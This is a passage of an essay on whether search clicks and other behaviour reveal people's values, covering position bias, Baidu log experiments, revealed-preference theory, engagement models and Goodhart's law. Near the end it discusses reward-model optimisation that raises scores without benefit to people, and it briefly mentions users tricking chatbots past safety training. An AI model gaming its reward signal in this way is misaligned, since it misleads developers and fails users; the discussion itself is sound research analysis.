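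Joachims and colleagues connect their approach to the economic theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people know their options when they choose. The eye-tracking data show that this assumption is reasonable for results listed above the one a user clicked, which is why the main rule works.

However, the rule extracts very little from the gambling session. The person clicked result 1 at 23:10 and again at 23:50, but neither click yields a comparison because there were no higher results to skip. Only the click on result 3 at 23:12 shows a preference, probably for one page about gambling debt over two others. The 25-minute visit to the free-spins page adds no comparisons, though it would count most if a developer went by dwell time.

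The rule also produces only comparisons that favor a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, so it can never confirm that the engine's first choice was right. A system trained only on these comparisons could satisfy all of them by reversing each list. A developer therefore needs additional data or a limit on how far the new ranking can depart from the old one.

The experiment's conditions favoured clicks as evidence of preferences. The questions had correct answers, and the judges knew what each student was looking for. A reader of the gambling session's log can't tell whether the person wanted a loan, a debt charity or a way to tell their family. The participants were all students, and the researchers had removed the advertisements from the page.

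### Correcting for position

Comparisons discard many clicks, including every click on a first result with nothing above it. The main alternative keeps all the clicks and adjusts them for how likely people are to look at each position. In its simplest form, the model is

P(click) = P(examined) × P(attractive)

The chance that a searcher clicks a result depends on how likely they are to look at its position and how likely they are to click the result once they look at it.

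For example, suppose an engine shows the same page of results 1,000 times. Result 1 gets 180 clicks and result 3 gets 90. By raw counts, result 1 is twice as popular. But if searchers examine the first position 90% of the time and the third only 30% of the time, then

- result 1 has an attractiveness of 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20
- result 3 has an attractiveness of 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

so the order reverses, and result 3 should move up.

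Inverse propensity weighting makes the same correction during model training. It counts each click as one divided by the propensity, which is the chance that a searcher examines that position. The 180 clicks on result 1 then count as 200, and the 90 on result 3 count as 300. These totals estimate how many clicks each result would have received if all 1,000 searchers had looked at it.

The method becomes unstable for positions that few people examine. If only 2% of searchers reach a position, a single accidental click there counts as fifty interested readers. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, limits this by raising any examination rate below 10% of the first position's rate to that level. No click can then count more than ten times as much as a click on the first result, but the lowest positions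 don't receive their full correction.

The engine also needs the examination rates. It can't track the eyes of millions of users, but it can estimate the rates by randomising positions. Suppose it swaps results 1 and 3 for a random half of users, and the same page gets clicks from 18% of users when it is first and 6% when it is third. The page hasn't changed, so the difference must come from its position, which means people examine third place about a third as often as first. This gives only the ratio between the two rates, which could be 90% and 30% or 60% and 20%, but either pair produces the same ranking.

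Randomising the order of results means showing some users worse results, so researchers often look for cases where a page has already appeared in different positions. If a company tested two ranking systems, the same page may have appeared second under one and fourth under the other. This method is less reliable because the page may have moved for a reason that also affects clicks. For instance, if a search engine moves a football club's website up on match days, when more people want it, the extra clicks will look like an effect of position.

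If results never change places, the two factors can't be separated. In the example above, the engine always showed one page first and the other third, so the click counts fit two explanations equally well.

| | Examined, 1st place | Attractive, 1st result | Examined, 3rd place | Attractive, 3rd result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 90% | 0.20 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Explanation B | 90% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.10 |

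Both explanations predict 180 and 90 clicks per thousand. The third result is better under the first explanation and worse under the second. A billion more searches with the same fixed order would not show which explanation is right.

An engineer can link the first three positions without showing every page in all of them, if some pages move between first and second place and others between second and third. Hager proves that similar pages in different positions can sometimes link those positions as a single moving page would, if the model gives similar pages similar scores. This becomes harder as the model uses more features to describe each page, because fewer pages count as similar. Hager still recommends randomisation in many practical cases.

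Trust bias creates a further problem because it affects people who have already looked at both results. If an engineer took the examination rates from eye-tracking, the first two positions would have nearly the same rate, and the correction would barely change the click counts. The engineer would then attribute the first result's extra clicks to its attractiveness. Researchers have built models with additional terms for trust, but the engineer has to know which biases to include.

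Joachims and colleagues suggest that the quantity of clicks might more than compensate for their lower quality if a system learns from them as comparisons. A larger log does help with random errors, such as accidental clicks, because they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a bias that most people share. If 15 out of 24 students choose the worse of two results because it is in first place, most of a million students with the same habit will choose it too.

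### The corrections on Baidu's real logs

Researchers have tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks. They typically take pages that experts have rated, write a program that "clicks" on them according to a model of user behaviour, and check whether the correction recovers the ratings. This can show that the mathematics is right, but not that real users behave as the researchers assume.

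Baidu, the Chinese search engine, released a dataset that provides a much harder test. It contains over 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of 397,572 query-page pairs. Hager and his co-authors tested six correction methods on part of it. They trained on the clicks from about 1.8 million sessions and used the expert ratings only to judge the resulting rankings.

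The log clearly contained position bias. Four ways of estimating it gave similar answers, and correcting for it improved the models' click predictions in every case the researchers could measure. If clicks were a good guide to what experts consider relevant, the corrected models should also have ranked pages better.

They hardly did. The measure in the table, DCG@10, combines the experts' ratings of the top ten results and gives more weight to those ranked higher. A higher score is better.

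| Training objective | No correction | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Score each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Score the results as a list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, which stresses errors that affect the ranking most | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Some of the small gains were statistically significant, but the choice of training objective mattered far more than the correction. A random order scored 6.69. BM25, an old formula that rates a page mainly by how well its words match the query, scored 9.54 and beat every model in the table. Some models took BM25's scores as an input, and training on clicks made even these rank pages worse than BM25 alone.

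Corrections had larger effects when the researchers used them while training a language model from scratch, and some made the results worse. The best model, which used no correction, scored 8.48. Adding inverse propensity weighting reduced its score to 7.45. Another model with the same kind of weighting scored 6.30, worse than a random order.

Hager considers several explanations. One is that people may behave in more complicated ways than the simple model assumes. A later experiment in the thesis supports this, as some click models that described behaviour in more detail ranked pages better than the simple ones. Another is that the experts and the users disagreed about relevance. A user might want a page they can act on, while an expert only judges whether it matches the query.

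The two datasets also differed. The clicks came from the top ten results, while the experts rated pages drawn from the top thousand candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. Word matching may be good at spotting a page on the wrong subject, and a model trained only on top-ten results gets few examples of such pages. Only about 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. BM25's better result is therefore weaker evidence against clicks than it first appears.

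The results still weaken the second premise. If experts are the right judges of relevance, clicks were a poor guide to it on Baidu, and correcting them for position helped little. If users are the right judges, the disagreement with experts may not matter, but then the developer has no independent standard for checking the corrected clicks. Better prediction of clicks can't replace that standard, because a model can predict clicks well by learning people's biases along with their preferences.

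These findings come from one search engine, and Hager warns against treating that engine as representative. Most of the click-trained models beat a random order even without correction, so the findings don't show that clicks are useless for ranking.

### Adding judgements that do not come from clicks

Some companies with large click logs now supplement them with judgements from language models. One example is eBay, which suggests search phrases that sellers can bid on for advertising space. *LLMDistill4Ads*, a paper by eBay researchers (Dey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), explains that clicks alone are a poor basis for these suggestions because 95% of items receive none. Shoppers probably haven't rejected most of these items, since items low in the ranking get few views.

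eBay's search system also removes items that it considers irrelevant to a query before buyers see them. A model trained on clicks never learns whether buyers would have wanted the removed items, and so it inherits the filter's mistakes. No correction for position can repair this. If the examination rate is zero, there are no clicks to reweight, and the only way to find out what buyers think of an item is to show it to them.

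The researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to rate whether phrases suited items, then trained a smaller model on those ratings and on clicks. A model trained on clicks alone produced a median of 7 relevant phrases per item that eBay's other systems had missed, and Mixtral rated 60% of its new phrases as suitable. The best model trained on both sources produced 12, with 71% rated as suitable. Because that model was trained on Mixtral's ratings, those ratings are weak evidence of improvement.

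A 12-day trial with real sellers is more convincing. Dey and colleagues report that when eBay replaced the click-only model with the combined one, sales rose by 51% and sellers adopted 12% more suggested phrases per item. But sales are still behaviour, and they don't show whether people were later glad of what they bought.

Apple's App Store is a similar case in general product search. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural relevance (whether people tend to click or download a result) from textual relevance (how well a result fits the words of the query). They had plenty of behavioural data but few expert judgements of textual relevance. A language model they trained specifically for the task did better than a much larger general one, and they used it to generate millions more judgements.

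Adding these judgements improved the App Store's ranking by both standards. In a worldwide trial, the conversion rate (how often searches lead to the action Apple wants) rose by 0.24%. The largest gains came from rare queries, which had too little user behaviour to learn from.

Behavioural and textual relevance are evidently different, but they don't have to conflict. In the App Store, information about what a query meant helped the system predict what people would do. This is useful to a developer interested in preferences, but the language model's judgements are most valuable where the log has little data. In those cases, the system relies on the model's assessment of what suits the query, with little evidence of what the person who typed it preferred.

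### Time on a page and searches without a click

Dwell time might help distinguish a satisfying click from a disappointing one, but the evidence is mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them. They also cite a study of search by Kelly and Belkin, who found that reading time did not indicate relevance because it varied so much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues got better results by combining reading time with other signals, including how the person left the results page.

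The gambling session shows why the task matters. If the person found a helpline number during the 12-second visit at 23:10 and called it, they might well have searched for help with their debts next, perhaps because someone on the phone suggested it. Most simple measures would still count the visit as a failure, and the new query two minutes later seems to confirm that.

The difference in length between the two visits mostly reflects the difference between a page of advice and a slot machine, which people spend time playing. So the 25-minute visit may not have been a success, even though the person did no further searching afterwards. It would make more sense to compare the 25 minutes with how long other people stay on free-spins pages, or with this person's own earlier visits. Even then, a long visit could mean that they enjoyed the game, were trying to win back their losses or had fallen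 asleep with the page open.

Searches that end without a click are even harder to interpret. In the part of Baidu's log that Hager analysed, about 53% of sessions contained no click. Some of these users must have given up, but others probably found the answer in the extracts on the results page. The examination model doesn't account for this second group, because it assumes that someone who didn't click either never looked at the result or didn't find it attractive. When an extract answers the question completely and the user leaves without clicking, the model lowers the result's score.

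AI summaries make this problem worse. Many search engines now use a language model to write an answer at the top of the results page, which gives people another way to finish without clicking. The summary also pushes the other results down, so examination rates estimated before it appeared may no longer be accurate. The student experiments and Baidu's log both date from before such summaries became common.

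There is no reason to expect every result to lose the same share of its clicks, and uneven losses matter more. Suppose 400 people who ask whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold remedy click on a health service's page, and another 200 click on a forum where people describe their own experiences. The search engine then adds a summary of the health service's advice. Of the people who would have opened the health service's page, 350 find the summary sufficient and don't click. The forum readers still want to hear from other people, so they click as before. The log now contains 50 clicks for the health service and 200 for the forum. Clicks have gone from two to one for the health service to four to one for the forum, although nobody's preference has changed.

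## From preferences to values

The third premise is that searchers' preferences show what they value. This would be uncertain even if a developer could correct every click for position and trust, and so knew exactly which results each searcher preferred, because people often choose things they regret an hour later. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about what an observer can learn from such choices.

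### Six things an assistant could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that a developer might want an AI system to follow. The table applies them to the moment in the gambling session when the person types "free spins no deposit" and an assistant has to respond.

| Target | The system does | Response at 23:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Lists free-spin offers |
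| Expressed intentions | what the person means | Lists only offers that really need no deposit |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Lists offers, and suggests more of them the next night |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if they were rational and informed | Depends on what they would want once they knew the odds and the small print |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the person | Suggests something else, such as the debt page from 23:12 |
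| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines this | Depends on whose moral view it follows |

Gabriel sees some advantages in revealed preferences. A system can observe them and react to them in real time, and economists have studied them thoroughly. But behaviour gives reliable information only about situations people have faced, which leaves out most emergencies. People also prefer things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction or a habit of heavily discounting the future. Some preferences concern how other people live, and some are malicious.

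A developer could try to filter out the mistakes and keep only informed preferences. Gabriel points out that this means correcting the preferences found in the data rather than just recording them. Filtering also leaves some harmful goals in place. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume, who held that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, so someone who knows the exact odds may still want to gamble.

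Interests avoid that problem, and most people agree on the core ones, such as health, security and relationships. But a system with information about everyone's interests still needs principles for weighing one person's against another's, which is partly why Gabriel favours values.

His values are moral principles, so they are narrower than what a person would endorse on reflection. The things they would endorse are closer to informed preferences, except that reflection also means questioning the goal itself. The gambler has to ask whether free spins are a good deal, and also whether they want to be someone who spends their evenings gambling.

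Gabriel argues that no record of what people do can establish what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this point to clicks, noting that a person's click on a link may neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

### Samuelson, Sen and Frankfurt

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to explain what shoppers buy without guessing at what they feel. His theory requires consistency, so a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another should never buy the second when they can afford the first. When choices satisfy a somewhat stronger version of this rule, an economist can rank all the options and write down a utility function that the shopper acts as if they were maximising.

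The gambling session seems to break the rule. The person opened a debt page at 23:12 and a casino site at 23:50, though both were one search away each time. An economist can keep the theory by describing the options more finely, so that reading about debt for the first time and reading about it again half an hour later count as different options. However, redescribing the options afterwards can make any series of clicks consistent. To decide which descriptions are fair, an observer needs information about the person that the log doesn't contain.

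The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that choices don't always reveal preferences. In one of his examples, a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but politely declines when only one is left. The guest's taste for apples hasn't changed, but an observer who knows nothing about manners would call the choices inconsistent. Sen also argued that people sometimes act from commitment, against their own preferences. A woman who spends an evening searching for a care home for an uncle she dislikes may be acting out of duty, and a system that inferred she enjoys the subject would be wrong about her in an important way.

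Amartya Sen objects to relying on preferences because people adapt them to their circumstances. In a passage Gabriel quotes, Sen writes that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than someone from a fortunate background. For example, a person who has only ever borrowed from payday lenders may search for the cheapest payday loan and never for a grant, so their clicks reflect what they think is available to them.

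Sen's objections concern what the observer is missing. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a conflict that would remain even if the observer missed nothing, between a person's desires and their desires about those desires. He compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One is glad to be an addict. The other hates the craving and does not want to act on it, but takes the drug anyway. Their behaviour may be the same, but only the willing addict endorses it.

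Almost everything in a search log comes from ordinary desires, such as for a product, a fact or a game. But someone who searches "how to stop gambling" about themselves wants to be free of the desire to gamble. "How to stop" queries are therefore among the best evidence of values in a log, even when the person spends only 12 seconds on the page they visit next.

Second-order desires are still only evidence of a person's values. A teenager who searches for how to stop being gay also has a desire about a desire, and it may come from fear of their parents. Frankfurt's distinction shows where to look for a person's values, but a second-order desire can be as mistaken or as adapted to bad circumstances as any other desire.

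### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the study of choices into an algorithm, which looks for a reward function (a formula that scores actions or outcomes) that would explain what someone does. Perfect rationality is too much to assume of people, so most versions allow for noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which the probability of a choice c is

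P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula developers use to train reward models on raters' comparisons.

The model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes aren't. Suppose someone who wants to quit gambling opens a casino page on nine evenings out of ten. With β = 1, the model rates the casino as worth about 2.2 points more to them than staying away, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Another year of such evenings would only increase the model's confidence in that estimate.

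The obvious remedy is to infer the person's mistakes along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone can't support this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns goals into actions, with all its biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, which specifies what they do in every situation:

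p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, so a larger log wouldn't help.

They give three extreme accounts that fit anyone's behaviour perfectly:

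- The person has no goals, and simply acts this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and their only goal is to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational, hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

A scientist would normally reject such accounts in favour of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and find that this doesn't rule them out. Any correct account must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that information into any of the three extreme accounts, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Another account, about as long as the sensible one, reverses every goal and treats the person as systematically bad at pursuing them.

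The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible account would have to quantify each such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. Neither caveat helps a developer much, because designing such a language would require already knowing the sensible account.

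### Three readings of one evening

The extreme accounts are useful for a proof, but nobody would believe them. The gambling session has at least three believable explanations.

| | Goal | How the person decides | Why they open the free-spins page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen gambler | To keep playing | Sensibly, given their goal | They have debts, and this game costs nothing |
| Lapsing quitter | To stop | Sensibly, except when the urge is strong | The urge returns half an hour after they read about debt |
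| Worried sister | To help her brother | Sensibly | She wants to see what the casinos keep sending him |

The keen gambler may have looked up how to stop because a partner insisted, and left the page after 12 seconds. The lapsing quitter may have found a helpline number in those 12 seconds. The sister may have skimmed the page, read about debts for four minutes and then spent 25 minutes on the terms of the offer. All three explanations fit the queries, clicks and times equally well. A developer could prefer one explanation because that kind of person is more common, but would need evidence from outside this session to know that.

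The choice matters because the three people need different things. A good assistant might find the keen gambler a cheap game, help the quitter block casino sites and give the sister the number of a support group for families.

A year of search logs would probably identify the sister, because hers would show no other casino visits. The assistant could also settle the matter by asking her one question. The gambler and the quitter are harder to separate, and the difficulty is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A year of alternating casino visits and searches for help fits both a gambler who sometimes feels guilty and a quitter who often fails. Which one an observer infers depends on whether the observer assumes that people mostly do what they want or that they often give in to temptation late at night.

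### What could break the tie

People make such judgements about each other all the time. Two strangers who saw the session and were told that the searches were all for the searcher's own benefit might well agree that the person had been trying to stop and had lapsed. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and mistakes that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a developer could give a machine a small set of them and let it infer the rest from data.

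Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality as one such assumption. It treats many apparent mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Someone who acts out of habit, for instance, avoids the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this has some idea of which errors to expect, and can give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the problem. The assumption doesn't obviously help with the session, because 25 minutes of thinking and 25 minutes of playing look the same in a log.

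The most helpful data would come from outside the search log. A developer could ask volunteers each morning which of the previous night's searches they were glad they made, and ask other people to mark where a stranger's session seems to go wrong. Records of people restricting their own future choices would also help. For example, many gamblers put themselves on self-exclusion lists, which require casinos to turn them away.

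Even a statement like "I regret it" is behaviour that has to be interpreted, and an observer who believes the person likes gambling can dismiss it as politeness. The developer has to assume that considered statements count for more than late-night clicks, and can't settle this by collecting more data.

The judges may also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other studies, people disagreed about the rational answer to a lottery puzzle, sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument, or gave different answers when the questions were reordered. Most judges may agree about someone with gambling debts who opens a casino page, but far fewer would agree about someone who already works sixty hours a week and searches for a second job.

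### When users disagree with themselves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when a company ignores such conflicts. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. In their model, the company wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

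Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views a series of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to visit the site at all, and it knows that the impulsive self may take over. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
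- W is the value of doing something else with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit then has two phases. The reflective self first gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The expected benefit S and the expected length T are therefore

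S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S is negative, the user stays away and both become zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, some possible sites look like this:

| Site | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
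| Slightly beyond that | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Visitors to two of these sites stay for ten items, but one site gives them twice the benefit of the original and the other gives them none. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell which of the two it is running. As the company makes its content more moreish, visits get longer until people suddenly quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues note that users who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most active.

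They prove that engagement can mislead in this way for only two reasons. The content that keeps people longest may be more moreish than the content that serves them best. Or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A search engine that judged pages by dwell time could make either mistake, by promoting a casino site or by promoting a recipe page with a long, unnecessary introduction.

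Engagement is a fair guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, then a company that maximises engagement costs the user at most

2β × T* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T* is the length of a visit to the site that would serve the user best. Take the original site as the best one, with T* = 5 and v₀ = 2, and suppose that α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The loss is then at most about 1.1 out of a benefit of 5. Searches for bus times and spelling may well meet these conditions, while searches for slot machines clearly don't.

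Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they don't test it on real users. It also leaves out parts of addiction, such as the way past use changes what people enjoy later. And it favors the reflective self by definition, so it assumes in advance that the quitter's wish to stop counts and the urge doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs a normative assumption of this kind.

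Under the model, a little survey data could make a large log more useful. Suppose people say they want to watch five items and the log shows that they watch nine. The number of extra items, four, equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8 and the content is very moreish. The company could also check whether satisfaction rises or falls with the length of a visit, and rely on behavioural data only where it rises. Surveys produce far less data than logs, but the company would need only enough answers to classify types of content rather than rank every page.

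### What pooling hides

The conflict discussed so far is within one person. A search engine or a reward model usually combines records from many people, which can hide how those people differ.

Imagine that 100 people search for "lose weight fast" and choose between two pages. Page A sets out a strict diet, and page B explains how to eat regular meals. Fifty-five people mildly prefer A, which is worth 1 point more to each of them than B. The other 45 have had eating disorders and choose B, because A would do each of them 20 points of harm. The log records 55 choices of A and 45 of B. A reward model trained on these choices scores A higher than B by ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2, and the search engine ranks A first for everyone.

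Across all 100 people, A is 845 points worse than B, because 55 people gain 1 point each and 45 lose 20 each. If the 45 had lost only 1 point each, A would have been 10 points better, and the log would have been identical, because a choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not by how much.

The missing fact, whether the person has had an eating disorder, is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the model that learns from them. It can vary between people or within one person, like the time of day or a passing mistake. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than Pell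 Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a score from a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each alternative. With two options, this is a majority vote, but with more, the result can depend on which other options people compared.

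Suppose the engine adds page C, which sells detox tea. The 55 rank the pages A, B, C, and the 45 rank them B, C, A. Page A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C. Page B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The new ranking protects the 45 only because a page that everyone ranks below B joined the comparison. The theorem assumes that people compare every pair equally often. In a search log, the engine determines which pages appear together, so the outcome would also depend on how often it showed C.

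Asking people to rate how strongly they feel would help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by ordinary regression learns the average utility of each option. In the diet example, this would put B first. But the method requires 20 points to mean the same thing to everyone, and search logs don't contain such ratings.

They also propose a method that learns a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the mixture without being given that information. When they penalised answers with uncertain scores, the model was much less likely to prefer answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. Applied to the diet pages, the method might reveal that people disagree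 about A, but it still couldn't recover how badly A harms the 45, because they make the same choices whether they lose 1 point or 20.

### Whether preferences can stand in for values

AI developers still rely on preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% don't specify whose values these are. Smart and colleagues argue that substituting preferences for values reduces complicated ideas, which depend on culture and circumstances, to choices between two options.

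Their figures need some caution. They collected papers that cite at least one of four influential works, most of them about training AI on human feedback, so a heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising. They report that annotators agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines values at all, so the 82% figure is more reliable than the 79% figure. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the audit doesn't cover the most recent work.

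Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why the substitution might be a mistake. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons, which involve richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty. A system given only the preference can't predict how it would carry over to a new situation. If someone skips a casino advertisement, they may have given up gambling or may simply dislike that casino, and the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about an advertisement for another casino.

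Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone who must choose between political freedom in a poor country and material security under a dictatorship may be unable to rank the two, and may not regard them as equal either. A utility function forces a ranking anyway. Preferences also vary with context and change over time, sometimes because of the AI system itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

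Researchers can also ask people about their values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use, and defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. A researcher can then ask someone to describe a choice they made according to their values. The gambler might mention closing a betting account because they had promised to be honest with their wife.

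What people say also needs interpretation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Two researchers who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). The answers averaged 40 words and probably reflect what first came to mind.

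Defenders of preferences can therefore reasonably reply that choices are useful evidence of values, without claiming that preferences are values. If someone says they want truthful answers and then repeatedly picks the ones with sources, their choices clarify what they meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow that learning from preferences can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Defenders can also point out that someone has to decide when to overrule a person's choices, and a developer who does so too readily will impose their own idea of a good life on people who knew what they were doing, such as keen gamblers who simply enjoy slot machines.

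The defence works well where mistakes are rare and people want similar things. For recipes and bus times, a developer can rely on behaviour and check it with an occasional survey. But many people who search for gambling, diets or payday loans have conflicting desires or would be harmed by what the majority prefers. For these searches, the developer should give a query like "how to stop gambling" more weight than what the person did in the 25 minutes that followed, and should ask the person before acting on either.

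## What happens when a system is trained to raise the measured signal

The fourth premise is that a system trained on search behaviour stays aligned with people's values as it optimises the signal. Someone who accepts every doubt in the previous sections could still find this plausible, because pages that get more clicks are presumably better on average, so a system that gets more clicks should serve people better.

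A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Even a proxy that is accurate on average can fail in training, because training favours the outputs with the highest scores, and a very high score is more likely than an ordinary one to contain a large error. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. How badly it fails depends largely on the kind of error in the proxy.

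### Picking the best of 1,000 pages

Suppose an engine has 1,000 candidate pages for a query. Each page's true value to the searcher, V, follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The engine can't see V. It sees a signal U, which adds independent noise X from the same distribution:

U = V + X

In a simple model, the click signal for each of 1,000 pages is the page's value to the searcher plus noise, which covers everything that attracts clicks without helping the searcher, such as a catchy title. Value and noise are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 draws from that distribution averages about 3.24, so an engine that ranked pages by value would pick a page with a value of about 3.24 on average. The signal has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the highest of 1,000 signals averages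 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Value and noise contribute equally to the signal, so the page with the highest signal has an average value of about 2.3.

A developer could accept this. The score overstates the page's value by a factor of two, but a value of 2.3 is still far better than the average of 0 for a random page. Optimising harder also helps, since with a million candidates the best signal averages 6.9 and the chosen page is worth about 3.4.

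### When the noise has heavy tails

The outcome changes if the noise is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, the noise might exceed a large number t with a probability of about 1/(2t²). Such noise looks much like normal noise most of the time, but it exceeds 10 for about one page in 200, which normal noise practically never does.

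Among 1,000 pages, the largest noise term is typically around 27. A page's value rarely goes beyond 3 in either direction, so it hardly affects which page wins, and the chosen page is worth only about 0.1 on average. With a million candidates, that average falls below 0.01. As the number of candidates grows, the winning page's score keeps rising, but the page itself becomes almost no better than a random one.

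Developers usually penalize a language model during training for moving away from its earlier behavior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of its answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can't rule out a rise in the score without any benefit to people. Suppose one answer in two million has a noise score above 1,000, and training raises this to one in 100. The average score rises by at least 10, yet the divergence is only about 0.09, compared with about 5.9 for always choosing the best of 1,000 answers. The other 99% of answers stay as they were, so people are no better off. With rarer and more extreme answers, the same gain requires even less divergence.

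To test whether the noise in real signals is heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the text they found was so improbable that a model using it for 1% of its answers would have a divergence of about 13 and a negligible gain.

That research didn't test clicks, but a click rate can't exceed 100%, and a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic version of the problem. Dwell time has no upper limit, so a developer who uses it as a reward should at least cap it.

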